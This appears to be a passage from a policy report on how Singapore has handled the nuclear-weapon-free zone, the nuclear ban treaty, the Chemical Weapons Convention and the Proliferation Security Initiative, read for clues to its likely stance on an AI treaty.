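China seemed ready to take up this offer. In July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, told reporters that China had committed to signing without reservation, according to DW's *Will nuclear powers help keep nukes out of Southeast Asia?* (2025). He indicated that Russia would sign too, although Moscow had not commented. Two analysts DW interviewed thought the gesture meant little. Joshua Kurlantzick of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that China was unlikely to need nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia anyway.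 Zachary Abuza of the US National War College predicted that China would not keep to the terms, since its missile submarines patrol the South China Sea. The protocol does not clearly forbid such patrols, because its explicit bans are on using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

China had probably still not signed the protocol by late 2026. In October 2025 a Singaporean diplomat at the UN still spoke of exploring individual signatures (Wong, 2025, *Statement by Matthew Wong*). Chinese and ASEAN leaders met in Manila on 16 November 2026, and Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) lists a trade upgrade and documents on energy and forestry among the results, but not the protocol. China would have had good reason to publicise a signature at that meeting, but one newspaper's omission is weak evidence that it had not signed.

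Matthew Wong also said in his statement that Singapore will work with the nuclear-armed states on their concerns but, like the rest of ASEAN, wants them to sign and ratify the protocol without reservations. The treaty forbids its members from making reservations, but the protocol has no such clause, so the demand on the five is political. The demand still makes sense, because a promise never to use nuclear weapons in the zone would mean little if a nuclear-armed state could reserve a right to use them there in self-defence. But insisting on it has left the zone without any promise from the five for thirty years.

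Singapore will have more influence over the protocol in 2027, when it takes the ASEAN chair (Daily Tribune, *ASEAN reports 80% progress on SCS CoC, maintains Myanmar stance*, 2026). The zone's current five-year action plan ends that year, and ASEAN is due to bring its resolution on the zone to the UN, as it does every second year. If Singapore accepted a Chinese signature with a small reservation to get a deal, it would be changing its position.

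### From voting for negotiations to abstaining on the result

A General Assembly resolution opened negotiations on the ban treaty in late 2016. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor records that Singapore voted for the resolution and took part in the talks in 2017. The United States and the other nuclear-armed states did not take part.

On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore was the only state to abstain (Tabirian, 2017, *Global Nuke Ban Adopted at U.N*). The other nine members of ASEAN at the time voted in favour, according to a statement by the co-convenors of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts who work on nuclear policy.

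Singapore has kept the same position since. Every year through 2025, it abstained on the General Assembly's resolution supporting the treaty. It also voted for a broader disarmament resolution as a whole but abstained on paragraphs that mentioned the treaty. In 2025 nobody called a vote on those paragraphs, but Singapore still spoke to restate its view (Permanent Mission of Singapore to the UN, *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After the Vote on A/C.1/80/L.55*, 2025).

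Singapore sent observers to all three meetings of the nuclear ban treaty's members, in 2022, 2023 and 2025, though it made no statement at the third. It is now the only one of the ten states in the original zone that has not signed the treaty.

The ban treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 and was due to end on 4 December. The treaty then had 75 parties and 26 more signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). allAfrica's report of the opening does not mention Singapore. Singapore's record suggests that it would have sent observers again without changing its policy.

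### Singapore's stated reasons

Singapore gave the fullest explanation of its position on the ban treaty in October 2017, in *Statement by Mr John Khoo* (Khoo, 2017). Khoo told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that Singapore had negotiated in good faith and regretted that the negotiating conference had not fully taken its concerns into account. He said the ban treaty should not affect its parties' rights and obligations under the NPT, the test ban treaty, the law of the sea convention or the treaties that set up nuclear-weapon-free zones. Singapore listed the same agreements again in November 2025.

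Khoo's second argument was that disarmament would make meaningful progress only when "all relevant parties" joined in. He asked states to find a realistic place for the ban in a system anchored by the NPT. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) used much the same language to explain the country's abstention that year.

Neither statement specified the wording that Singapore wanted to change. It was most likely Article 18 of the ban treaty, on its relationship with other agreements. That article leaves members' obligations under existing agreements intact only where they are consistent with the ban, so the ban comes first in a conflict. Article 18 also mentions only obligations, while Singapore always refers to rights and obligations, and rights such as free passage may matter more to a port state.

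| | Southeast Asian zone treaty | Ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the law of the sea | Leaves every state's rights untouched | Protects existing obligations only if consistent with the ban |
| Visits by foreign warships | Each member decides | No article on visits |
| Nuclear-armed states that have joined | None known to have signed the protocol | None of nine |
| Singapore's neighbours | All signed | All signed |
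| Singapore | Ratified in 1997 | Abstained in 2017, not signed |

The first row of the table fits Singapore's explanation well. The zone treaty contains almost exactly the protection that Singapore says the ban lacks, and Singapore ratified it quickly. This shows that the complaint is specific and that another treaty had already addressed it, but it does not prove that the clause determined Singapore's choices.

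The practical risk of joining the ban is harder to pin down. If a submarine with nuclear missiles passes through the Singapore Strait, the law of the sea obliges the coastal states not to hamper it. The ban forbids members to assist anyone in possessing or using nuclear weapons, and a campaigner might argue that piloting or refuelling the submarine counts as assistance. Most governments would probably reject that argument, but a state whose income depends on the strait may want to avoid the dispute altogether. Singapore has not publicly offered this example, so it is only a guess at the government's concern.

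### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the ban say that it adds to the older treaties without weakening them. Mely Caballero-Anthony, a professor at a Singapore university, made this case in APLN's *TPNW First Meeting of States Parties*. She wrote that for most of ASEAN the ban is a logical extension of the Southeast Asian zone, and reported that speakers throughout the members' first meeting agreed that it builds on the NPT. Participants at the 2026 review conference also said that the ban complements the NPT, the nuclear test ban treaty and the regional zones, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

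Singapore's neighbours had similar worries at first. According to NTI, Vietnam, Cambodia and Myanmar said during the 2017 negotiations that the ban should be compatible with the zone treaty. They judged the final text compatible enough and voted for it. Six ASEAN members had ratified the ban by mid-2022 and belong to both treaties.

This is a good answer to the claim that the ban would undermine the zone, and Singapore's objection seems weakest there. It is less convincing on the law of the sea, because even if states declare that two treaties complement each other, Article 18 still determines which one prevails when they conflict. Singapore could have signed and attached a statement of how it read the article, as states often do. Its decision not to suggests either that it wanted firmer protection than a statement could give or that the clause was not its only reason for not signing.

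### Other explanations for the abstention

The best-known alternative explanation is Singapore's defence relationship with the United States, which opposed the ban from the beginning. US warships and aircraft have used facilities in Singapore under an agreement dating from 1990. Singapore might not have wanted to sign a treaty that Washington had urged its partners to reject, or to give that reason publicly. This is an inference, because Singapore's published explanations never mention the relationship.

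The evidence that defence ties kept Singapore out of the treaty is mixed. The Philippines, a formal treaty ally of the United States, and Thailand, another long-standing ally, have both ratified the ban. Singapore voted to start the negotiations and joined them even though the United States stayed away. If the Ban Monitor, which wants Singapore to join, is right that Singapore already complies with every prohibition, including those on assistance and on stationing by other states, Singapore could sign without ending its defence cooperation. But a government that complies may still fear disputes over whether it does. Defence ties probably made Singapore more cautious about the text, but they seem unlikely to be the whole explanation.

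Singapore might also see some value in nuclear deterrence. In September 2025 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that mutually assured destruction had deterred the use of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, despite a few near misses. But one remark about history is weak evidence, and Khoo had told the UN that only the complete elimination of nuclear weapons could guarantee that nobody would use them.

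Singapore also cites the absence of the nuclear-armed states as a reason for not joining the ban. It does not always require their participation, because it ratified the zone treaty when none of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had signed the protocol. The zone could still be useful without them, since it bound ten neighbours to each other and let them check on each other. The ban's main purpose, however, is to eliminate arsenals whose owners reject it. Singapore may therefore be willing to join without the major powers only when a treaty works without them. An agreement to limit frontier AI could do very little without the United States and China, so this explanation, like Singapore's habit of ratifying after others, suggests that it would wait for both.

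Despite pressure from its neighbours, Singapore has for years been the only country in Southeast Asia not to sign the nuclear ban treaty, which has somewhat hurt its reputation as a supporter of disarmament. Support from the rest of ASEAN would therefore not be enough to ensure that Singapore joined an AI treaty.

Singapore cast the only abstention in the 2017 vote on the ban treaty and has explained its decision repeatedly since. A yes vote would not have obliged it to sign. At least 21 of the 122 states that voted yes had neither signed nor joined by the end of 2026, and Singapore could have done the same without drawing attention. Its vote for the final text of an AI treaty would therefore probably be a better sign that Singapore meant to join than the same vote from many other governments. Its support for opening negotiations would be much weaker evidence, since it also supported opening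 negotiations on the ban.

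## The Chemical Weapons Convention and inspection of private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members from making, holding, transferring or using chemical weapons, and it allows inspectors to visit ordinary factories. Singapore had nothing to destroy when it ratified in 1997, but it had a chemical industry that the treaty's governing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has described as "advanced and expanding" (OPCW, 2017). The nuclear treaties had mostly made work for officials, but this one also required private companies to apply for licences, report what they made each year and let foreign inspectors into their plants.

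### Which chemicals the convention covers

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses, so the convention defines a weapon largely by purpose. Singapore's implementing law, the Law Revision Commission's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000* (2000), does the same. A toxic chemical, or a precursor (an ingredient for making one), counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine bought for an attack is therefore a weapon, even though a waterworks can legally hold the same chemical.

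Inspectors cannot check every toxic chemical, so the convention sorts the most worrying ones into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no commercial use, including the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas, the poison ricin and a few close precursors. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, an ink solvent from which a weapon maker could produce mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. The convention also covers plants that make large amounts of other "discrete organic chemicals", a broad class of carbon compounds, because some of those plants could switch to making more dangerous chemicals.

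Members can extend the schedules, and first did so in November 2019, when they added four entries to Schedule 1. The additions took effect in Singapore on 7 June 2020, according to Enviliance's *Singapore adds new substances covered by Chemical Weapons Prohibition Act*. Singapore needed only about six months because the act lets a minister update the list by order, without a new vote in Parliament.

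### Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections

Each member collects reports from its companies and sends the OPCW a yearly declaration. OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared plants to check the declaration. The table combines the licensing rules in Singapore's act with the inspection rules in Singapore Customs' *Inspections*.

| Class of chemical | Activities that need a licence in Singapore | Plants open to routine OPCW inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
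|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any use, production, possession or transfer | All declared plants | 24 hours | No fixed limit |
| Schedule 2 | Production, processing, consumption, import, export | Those above a set quantity in any of the past three years, or expecting to be next year | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Production, import, export | Those making over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
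| Other discrete organic chemicals | Production above 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of any one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Those making over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Plants that handle more dangerous chemicals get less warning of an inspection. Five days' notice would give a dishonest manager time to remove evidence, although samples might still show traces of an undeclared chemical. Singapore Customs describes routine inspections as cooperative rather than investigative, so they are better suited to detecting careless records and clumsy cheating than a well-hidden weapons programme.

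A member that has good reason to suspect another of a violation can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection. The accused state must accept it and provide access and evidence. No member requested one in the convention's first twenty-five years. As with the fact-finding missions in the Southeast Asian zone treaty, nobody knows how Singapore would behave if a rival government used the procedure against it.

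### The three years without a statute

The act took effect on 1 June 2000, three years after ratification. In *Second Reading Speech by Foreign Minister Prof S Jayakumar in Parliament*, Jayakumar (2000) said that companies had been making annual declarations voluntarily since 1997. He also said that trial inspections in Singapore and elsewhere had caused companies only minimal disruption.

Voluntary reporting gave Singapore the information it needed for its declarations, but the act's licences, powers of entry and penalties did not yet exist. Jayakumar gave no reason for the delay. If a company had kept a production line out of its report, the government would have had to rely on persuasion or on laws written for other purposes. Persuasion was probably workable because, according to his speech, fewer than 60 companies would need licences.

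Unlike with the Additional Protocol, Singapore committed to the Convention before it could compel its own companies to help. That is somewhat encouraging about how soon Singapore might ratify a new treaty, but less so about how well it could enforce the treaty in the first few years.

### What the act requires

The main offence covers anyone who uses, develops, produces, acquires, stockpiles or transfers a chemical weapon. It also covers anyone who knowingly helps another person do something the convention forbids states to do. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment and a fine of S$1 million. The offence applies to Singapore citizens anywhere and to everyone aboard Singapore-registered ships and aircraft. The Public Prosecutor must consent before a case about conduct abroad goes to court.

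Someone who handled a weapon, such as a freight agent, has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was, or that they took reasonable steps to inform the authorities as soon as they could after finding out.

The act's definitions of import and export exclude goods that arrive and leave on the same ship without being landed. If goods are landed and another ship takes them away, the definitions cover both movements, so a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical would generally need a licence in transhipment. The act also allows the government to make regulations that would hold a ship in port until its master complied. The main regulations, Singapore Statutes Online's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 2007* (2007), contain no such rule.

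Operating without a licence carries up to ten years in prison for Schedule 1 chemicals and up to two years for the rest. Companies must also keep records and file reports, and Customs can demand information from anyone whose knowledge is relevant to Singapore's declaration. Failing to report carries a fine of up to S$6,000, six months in prison, or both, and Customs can settle such a case for up to S$5,000 without going to court. These sums are trivial for a chemical manufacturer. Losing the licence is probably a stronger deterrent, as is the personal liability of directors and managers, whom courts can punish alongside the company if they consented to an offence or caused it by neglect.

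Inspectors may enter with the consent of the person in charge or with a magistrate's warrant. Customs and police officers are automatically national inspectors, who check compliance with Singapore's own law. They can search, take samples, copy documents, photograph the site and record interviews with staff. International inspectors have the powers the convention gives them, and Customs applies for a warrant on their behalf if a company refuses entry. Anyone carrying out a warrant may use reasonable force, including breaking down a door.

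Jayakumar presented the requirement for consent or a warrant as a safeguard for companies. The requirement could conflict with Singapore's promise to other states to accept challenge inspections, because a Singapore magistrate could in principle refuse the warrant. However, the act requires everyone who exercises a power under it to have regard to Singapore's obligations under the convention, so a refusal seems unlikely.

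Companies also feared for their trade secrets. The act requires anyone who receives information about another person's affairs under the act or the convention to keep it confidential. The main exceptions are consent, Singapore's treaty obligations, enforcement, and public safety or security. The maximum penalty for a breach is a S$6,000 fine and twelve months in prison. But outside Singapore, the rule applies only to Singapore citizens and people on Singapore-registered ships and aircraft. It apparently would not cover a foreign inspector who leaked a manufacturing process after returning home, and the company would have to rely on the OPCW's own confidentiality rules. The confidentiality clauses of an AI treaty could have the same gap.

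### Who enforces it

Each member designates a national authority to deal with the OPCW and with its own companies. In 2000 Singapore's was an office in the Trade Development Board, whose main job was promoting trade. The 2001 edition of the *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (2000) gave the main powers to a director and did not list customs officers as authorised officers. An amendment transferred those powers to the head of Singapore Customs in December 2007. Customs was better suited to hold them because it already processed declarations for goods entering and leaving the country.

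In *Transcript of the Second Reading Speech for the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) (Amendment)*, Maliki Osman (2019), a senior minister of state, told Parliament that a weakness remained because the act controlled all scheduled chemicals crossing the border but only Schedule 1 chemicals moving within Singapore. He recalled that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had moved tonnes of precursors to its laboratory in the years before it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. His bill proposed requiring Customs approval to transport certain scheduled chemicals above set quantities. It also proposed giving inspectors powers to stop and board vehicles, seize goods and, in some circumstances, make arrests.

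These transport approvals seem not to have taken effect. They do not appear in the official text of the act, which includes amendments up to December 2021, or in the list of sections in Legal Wires' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000*, which describes the law as of March 2026.

Since 21 August 2023, Singapore Customs has shared control of 47 scheduled chemicals with two more agencies. The National Environment Agency regulates hazardous substances, and the Singapore Civil Defence Force, the country's fire and rescue service, regulates flammable materials. 3E, a company that tracks chemical regulation, reported that the environment agency took 35 of the chemicals and the civil defence force 12.

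Both agencies already controlled storage and transport, and Maliki had said that his transport approvals were modelled on their systems. The most likely explanation is that the government decided to put the chemicals under existing systems instead of building another one at Customs. For example, the National Environment Agency must now approve any trip carrying more than 50 kilograms of dimethyl methylphosphonate, a Schedule 2 chemical used in flame retardants, unless the purity is low enough for an exemption, according to the agency's *TradeNet Declaration for Scheduled Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Chemicals* (2023).

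The agencies' 2023 circular, *Joint Regulatory Control of Scheduled Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Chemicals*, also told companies that storage sites would face stricter security rules and that the police might join inspections. The changes responded to the risk of theft and terrorism, which OPCW inspections address only indirectly. Companies had about six months to comply, and 3E judged that the changes added to their burden. Singapore was still adding controls 26 years after it ratified the convention, although the OPCW probably would not have complained without them.

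### One plant, from licence to inspection

Suppose a company plans to make 450 tonnes of triethanolamine a year in Singapore, starting in March 2028. The chemical goes into detergents, cosmetics and cement. It is also on Schedule 3, because a weapon maker could use it to produce a type of mustard agent.

The company has to report its planned output to Customs before 15 September 2027, stating the quantity, purpose and site. It must apply for a licence at least 14 working days before production starts. Customs visits the plant to check the application and to explain how to prepare for an OPCW inspection. It can refuse a licence to an applicant that has made a false statement, has a conviction under the act or is not "fit and proper". The company can appeal to the minister within 30 days. It would probably also need approval from the environment agency or the civil defence force to store the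 chemical.

Once production has begun, the company reports its actual 2028 output before 31 January 2029. According to Singapore Customs' *Guide on Submission of Annual Declaration*, it certifies on a cover form that the figures are accurate. It must keep a copy until at least the end of 2033. If it decides to change its planned output, it must tell Customs at least 20 days before the change, and to make more than its licence allows, it must apply for an amendment. Customs uses the company's figures in Singapore's declaration to the OPCW.

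At 450 tonnes, the plant is over the 200-tonne threshold for routine inspection, so the OPCW may choose to inspect it. If it does, Customs receives at least 120 hours' notice and tells the company the visit's purpose, expected dates and number of inspectors. Malaysia's national authority, NACWC, says that a team generally has two or three. Customs officers visit beforehand to help the plant prepare.

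The inspection lasts no more than 24 hours. After a briefing on the plant's operations, the inspectors may tour the reactors, the waste treatment area, the warehouse, the workshops, the laboratories and the medical facility, where treatment records might show what staff had been exposed to. They compare the plant's records with the declaration and can take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Customs officers act as go-betweens to protect the company's confidential information. Afterwards the company can comment on a draft of the preliminary findings, and the OPCW returns the company's documents and sends a final report.

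If the manager turns the inspectors away at the gate, that is not in itself an offence, because the act exempts a refusal of consent when there is no warrant. Customs must then convince a magistrate that the plant is subject to inspection and that entry is necessary. With a warrant, the inspectors can force their way in, and anyone who wilfully obstructs them faces a fine of up to S$15,000 and a year in prison. A conviction would also be grounds for cancelling the licence. A stubborn manager could therefore embarrass the government by delaying the inspectors but could not keep them out for long.

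### How heavy the burden has been

According to the 1999 data that Jayakumar cited, fewer than 60 companies needed licences, and only eight of them were open to routine OPCW inspection. I found no later count of Singapore's declared sites and no total for OPCW inspections there, though the OPCW may have published them. The 101 companies that Singapore Customs consulted about the 2019 bill included members of an industry association as well as licence holders, so the figure is not a count of regulated companies.

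A rough upper estimate from the 1999 figures is that inspectors would have spent 32 days a year in Singapore's plants. This assumes that each of the eight companies had one plant, that all the plants handled Schedule 2 chemicals, and that the OPCW inspected each one every year for the full 96 hours. The true number was probably much lower, because inspections of Schedule 3 plants last at most 24 hours. The estimate leaves out Schedule 1 plants, where inspections have no time limit, and the larger but less visible burden of licences and paperwork. The industry may also have grown a good deal since 1999.

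Ministers described the effect on companies' commercial operations as "limited" in both 2000 and 2019. They were asking Parliament to pass a bill, so they had a reason to understate it. Still, Maliki reported that companies were generally amenable to the 2019 bill and that the government had accepted most of their suggestions. The convention seems to have been a small burden on Singapore, though a larger one than its nuclear commitments.

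Singapore also had a commercial reason to join. Jayakumar told Parliament that the convention progressively bans trade in its controlled chemicals with states that stay out. Under Singapore's own rules, for example, a licence holder can export a Schedule 2 chemical to a non-member only in diluted mixtures or consumer goods, and must first obtain a certificate from the end user, backed by the importing country's government. If Singapore had stayed out, its companies would have faced restrictions like these when they traded with members, which by April 2000 included the United States, China and Indonesia. For a trading country with a chemical industry, a few inspections were probably less of a burden than those restrictions.

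Singapore's record under the convention is good evidence that it will open private plants to foreign inspectors when staying out would mean losing trade. It provides much less evidence about whether Singapore would do so without that pressure. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an agreement whose members sold advanced chips only to each other.

Singapore has also done more than the convention requires. Its defence research organisation, DSO National Laboratories, is one of the laboratories that the OPCW has designated to analyse environmental and biomedical samples (Lim, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Lim Hong Huai*). Singapore also takes part in an OPCW working group on chemical forensics. Ratnam (2020), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Jaya Ratnam*, told the OPCW's annual conference that Singapore had hosted a course on responding to chemical emergencies for ten members from the region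 in December 2019. Singapore is a crowded city with its own reasons to want scientists who can identify a nerve agent, so this work is only modest evidence of its commitment to the treaty.

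## The Proliferation Security Initiative and the Deep Sabre exercises

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is Singapore's main political commitment against weapons of mass destruction. It concerns cargo in transit, whereas the country's nuclear and chemical commitments mostly concern material and factories inside its borders. Singapore has supported the PSI more visibly than most of the treaties, hosting four multinational exercises named Deep Sabre. But it appears to have taken neither of the two binding steps that would give the initiative's commitments legal force at sea.

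### How the initiative began and how Singapore joined

In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a freighter carrying a North Korean cargo to Yemen, after a tip from American intelligence. The ship flew North Korea's flag, but North Korea's registry had no vessel of that name, so the boarding was legal. The search turned up 15 Scud-type missiles, 15 warheads and a chemical used in missile fuel. But neither Spain nor the United States had a legal basis for seizing the cargo. Yemen claimed the missiles, and the ship continued its voyage.

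The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) describes this failure as a clear impetus for the initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in Poland on 31 May 2003. Eleven governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, released a statement of interdiction principles in Paris that September, according to the White House (2003). Interdiction means stopping, searching or seizing a shipment suspected of carrying WMD-related cargo.

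Singapore was not one of the eleven. It endorsed the principles sometime between then and August 2005, when it hosted its first exercise. The exact date is hard to establish because no depositary records endorsements. A new participant should announce its support publicly if it can, name a contact for urgent requests, review its own laws and be willing to take part in exercises and real operations. By December 2025, 116 states had endorsed the principles (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *APER Joint Statement*, 2025).

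The initiative has no secretariat or dedicated funding. The Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* describes an informal body of 21 states, the Operational Experts Group, that plans exercises and coordinates the initiative's other work. Singapore belongs to the group and arranged to host its 2017 meeting. The initiative's *Asia-Pacific Exercise Rotation* (2017) shows that Singapore also takes turns hosting exercises in the region with Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. Singapore joined after the founders, but it now does more of the initiative's work than most states that have endorsed it.

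### What participants agree to do

Participants commit to stopping transfers of WMD, missiles and related materials to or from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern". The principles do not list these states and groups (Proliferation Security Initiative, 2018). The participants in each operation decide who qualifies, based on whether the state or group is trying to acquire such weapons or helping others acquire them.

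Each participant agrees not to carry such cargoes itself. It also agrees to:

- board and search suspect ships that fly its own flag;
- "seriously consider" letting other states board those ships;
- stop suspect ships in its own waters, and make inspection a condition of entering its ports;
- require suspect aircraft to land for inspection, or deny them its airspace;
- inspect suspect ships and aircraft that use its ports or airfields for transhipment, and seize any WMD-related cargo.

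These commitments apply only as far as national and international law allow. A government therefore keeps them if it lets a cargo go because it has no legal power to seize it, or if it refuses a boarding request after seriously considering it. Singapore could endorse the principles without changing any law, although participants also agree to strengthen their laws where necessary.

The clause on transhipment probably matters most in Singapore. Most of the 116 states handle few containers in transit between other countries, while Singapore handles almost one-seventh of the world's container transhipment, according to Zaqy's speech opening the fourth exercise (*Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence*, 2021).

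### How an interdiction works

Suppose an intelligence service learns that a freighter registered in Panama is carrying nerve agent ingredients to a state under UN sanctions, and that it will pass Singapore in four days. The service alerts governments that might be able to act. Their legal options depend mainly on where the ship is.

On the high seas, the state whose flag a ship flies normally has to agree before anyone else boards it. The United States has a ship-boarding agreement with Panama, so American officials could ask Panama to confirm the ship's registration and authorise a search. Such agreements typically give the flag state two hours to refuse. They may cover boarding but not seizure, so a boarding party that found the chemicals could still need further permission to take them.

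If the freighter sails through the Singapore Strait without stopping, it has a right of transit passage, and Singapore may not hamper it. Singapore has slightly more power to act in its other coastal waters, where ships have only the weaker right of innocent passage. But the law of the sea convention does not list carrying weapons-related cargo among the activities that make passage non-innocent. Singapore could still ask the owner to divert the ship. In October 2003, for example, the United States reportedly asked a German company to divert the *BBC China*, which was carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. The ship went to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials searched it.

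If the freighter docks in Singapore, customs officers can search it and seize the chemicals under Singapore's export control law, whatever flag it flies. This is why the exercises usually end with a search in port. The Congressional Research Service compares the approach to a police officer stopping a car for a broken tail-light, because officials look for any lawful reason to act.

The initiative has one large gap because it covers only commercial transport, not a government's own ships or aircraft. In 2002 a Pakistani military aircraft collected missile parts in North Korea, and the initiative could not have prevented that flight even if it had existed then.

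### The four Deep Sabre exercises

| Exercise | Scale | Scenario | Main parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | About 2,000 people from 13 countries | Merchant ship carrying dual-use chemicals | Table-top exercise, boarding practice in harbour, pursuit at sea, port search |
| 27–30 October 2009 | About 2,000 people from 19 countries | Merchant ship carrying WMD-related materials | Table-top exercise, interdiction at sea, port search |
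| 27–30 September 2016 | Over 800 people from 21 countries | Merchant ship and a suspect container | Policy simulation, seminar, interdiction at sea, container search |
| 28–29 October 2021 | 130 people from 23 countries, mostly online | Movement of controlled substances and explosive materials | Talks, online symposium, table-top exercise |

The 2005 exercise was the initiative's seventeenth and its first in Southeast Asia. According to the defence ministry's release *Singapore hosts Proliferation Security Initiative Exercise* (2005), ten ships and six patrol aircraft took part. They were to track a target ship through busy shipping lanes in the South China Sea and escort it to Singapore for civilian agencies to search.

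The official aim was to help the participating countries and agencies work together. The defence minister also had a diplomatic aim. Teo (2005), in *Effective Multinational Cooperation to Counter Proliferation*, said that Singapore had invited several Asian governments to watch, hoping that a simulated operation would ease their concerns and persuade them to join.

In the 2009 scenario, a suspect ship was due to pass through Singapore waters. *Multinational, Inter-Agency Cooperation at PSI Exercise* (Quek, 2009) describes the planners gathering intelligence at the Changi Command and Control Centre before aircraft and ships went out to find the vessel. Nineteen countries attended, but the fact sheet from Singapore's Ministry of Defence shows ships or aircraft from only five: Singapore, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and the United States. The others sent people, and the personnel that year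 included diplomats, lawyers, and customs and immigration officers.

Singapore's armed forces, police, civil defence force, customs, immigration authority and port authority joined the port search in 2009. According to Teo (2009), in *Opening Address by Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Defence*, the purpose was to improve coordination between agencies, within each country and across borders. The domestic coordination was probably more useful to Singapore, since its own agencies would have to work together on a real search.

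The 2016 exercise involved fewer than half as many people. MINDEF's *Singapore hosts Third Proliferation Security Initiative Exercise* (2016) lists a policy simulation, a boarding at sea and a search of a shipping container. Singapore Customs led the search with the civil defence force and the armed forces unit that handles chemical, biological, radiological and explosive threats. Fulton's *US Joins Allies and Partners in Singapore for Deep Sabre 2016* (2016) reports that the US Navy also rehearsed cargo searches in harbour.

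It was also the first exercise to use Singapore's Information Fusion Centre, according to The Diplomat (2016). The centre, at Changi Naval Base, exchanges shipping information with 71 operations centres in 38 countries. MINDEF's *Curbing destruction* describes the centre's officers watching for ships suspected of carrying certain chemicals and alerting the forces at sea.

China attended the 2016 Deep Sabre exercise without having endorsed the initiative. Maliki (2016), in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence*, counted 18 states that had endorsed it and three that had not. Some of the 21 countries came only to the opening ceremony, so fewer than 21 trained. Maliki said the exercise was meant to build capacity and send smugglers a deterrent message.

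The 2021 exercise consisted of talks on current trends, a symposium led by the same armed forces unit, and a table-top exercise run by a school at a Singapore university, with no activities at sea (MINDEF, *Singapore Hosts Fourth Proliferation Security Initiative Exercise*, 2021). Participants in the table-top exercise had to draw up joint plans for stopping controlled materials. The 22 visiting countries, including China, India, Indonesia and Malaysia, attended online.

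The pandemic explains much of the fall to 130 people, but probably not all of it. Zaqy said that the initiative had moved away from military interdiction at sea towards export controls and stopping the financing of proliferation. But when Japan hosted the regional exercise in December 2025, its forces still trained at sea with those of Australia, South Korea and the United States.

### Since 2021

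Singapore hosted none of the regional exercises from 2022 to 2025. VOVWORLD's *Japan to host “Pacific Shield 25”* (2025) named Singapore as a participant in the Japanese exercise, though the joint statement lists no Singaporean forces in the live training. New Zealand announced that it would host in 2026, which would give each of the six hosts two turns since the rotation began in 2014, so Singapore's next turn could come as early as 2027. Singapore does not seem to have announced a fifth Deep Sabre, but Zaqy said in 2021 that it remained committed to hosting.

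### The dispute over the law of the sea

Russia and China were hesitant about the initiative from the beginning, and early in 2004 both questioned whether intercepting cargo in transit was legal or practical, according to the Arms Control Association. That April the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control WMD-related goods and their transhipment. American drafts had called on states to interdict shipments if necessary, but China objected, and the final text called only for cooperative action against trafficking, without explicitly endorsing interdiction. Russia had joined the initiative by the time of the first Deep Sabre exercise, but China still had not joined in 2018.

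Some of Singapore's neighbours also had doubts. They were understandably worried about sovereignty and free passage, since a government beside a busy strait might expect foreign navies to start stopping ships near its coast based on secret intelligence. The participants choose whom to target, and the principles set up no outside body to review those choices beforehand.

In 2005, Teo called such concerns "understandable" but answered that the principles limit every action to what national and international law already allow. He said existing law gave governments plenty of scope to act against smugglers, and the initiative helped them use that scope together.

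The text of the principles supports Teo's side of the argument. Nothing in it authorises a boarding that the law of the sea forbids, and a flag state can always refuse. But this means the initiative adds only speed and familiarity between officials. It could not by itself have given anyone the right to seize the missiles on the *So San*.

Supporters have also struggled to prove that the initiative gets results. In 2005 the US Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, credited it with 11 interdictions in nine months, and a year later another official claimed about two dozen in twelve months. The Congressional Research Service points out that these might have happened without the initiative. Officials disagree even about the *BBC China* interdiction, which some attribute to a separate operation.

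Critics were partly right to expect pressure for new rules, because the principles commit participants to strengthening international law where necessary. The United States later sought boarding agreements and a treaty on the transport of WMD. Those rules bind only states that accept them, so they are not the unilateral policing that critics feared.

Singapore has as much reason as any government to worry about free passage for ships. In July 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted a Singapore-led resolution reaffirming merchant ships' rights in international straits. PortNews' *IMO adopts Singapore-led resolution on protection of vital shipping lanes* (2026) reports that 30 states co-sponsored it, including Indonesia and Malaysia. Singapore would hardly have spent sixteen years promoting the Proliferation Security Initiative if it had thought the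 initiative endangered those rights.

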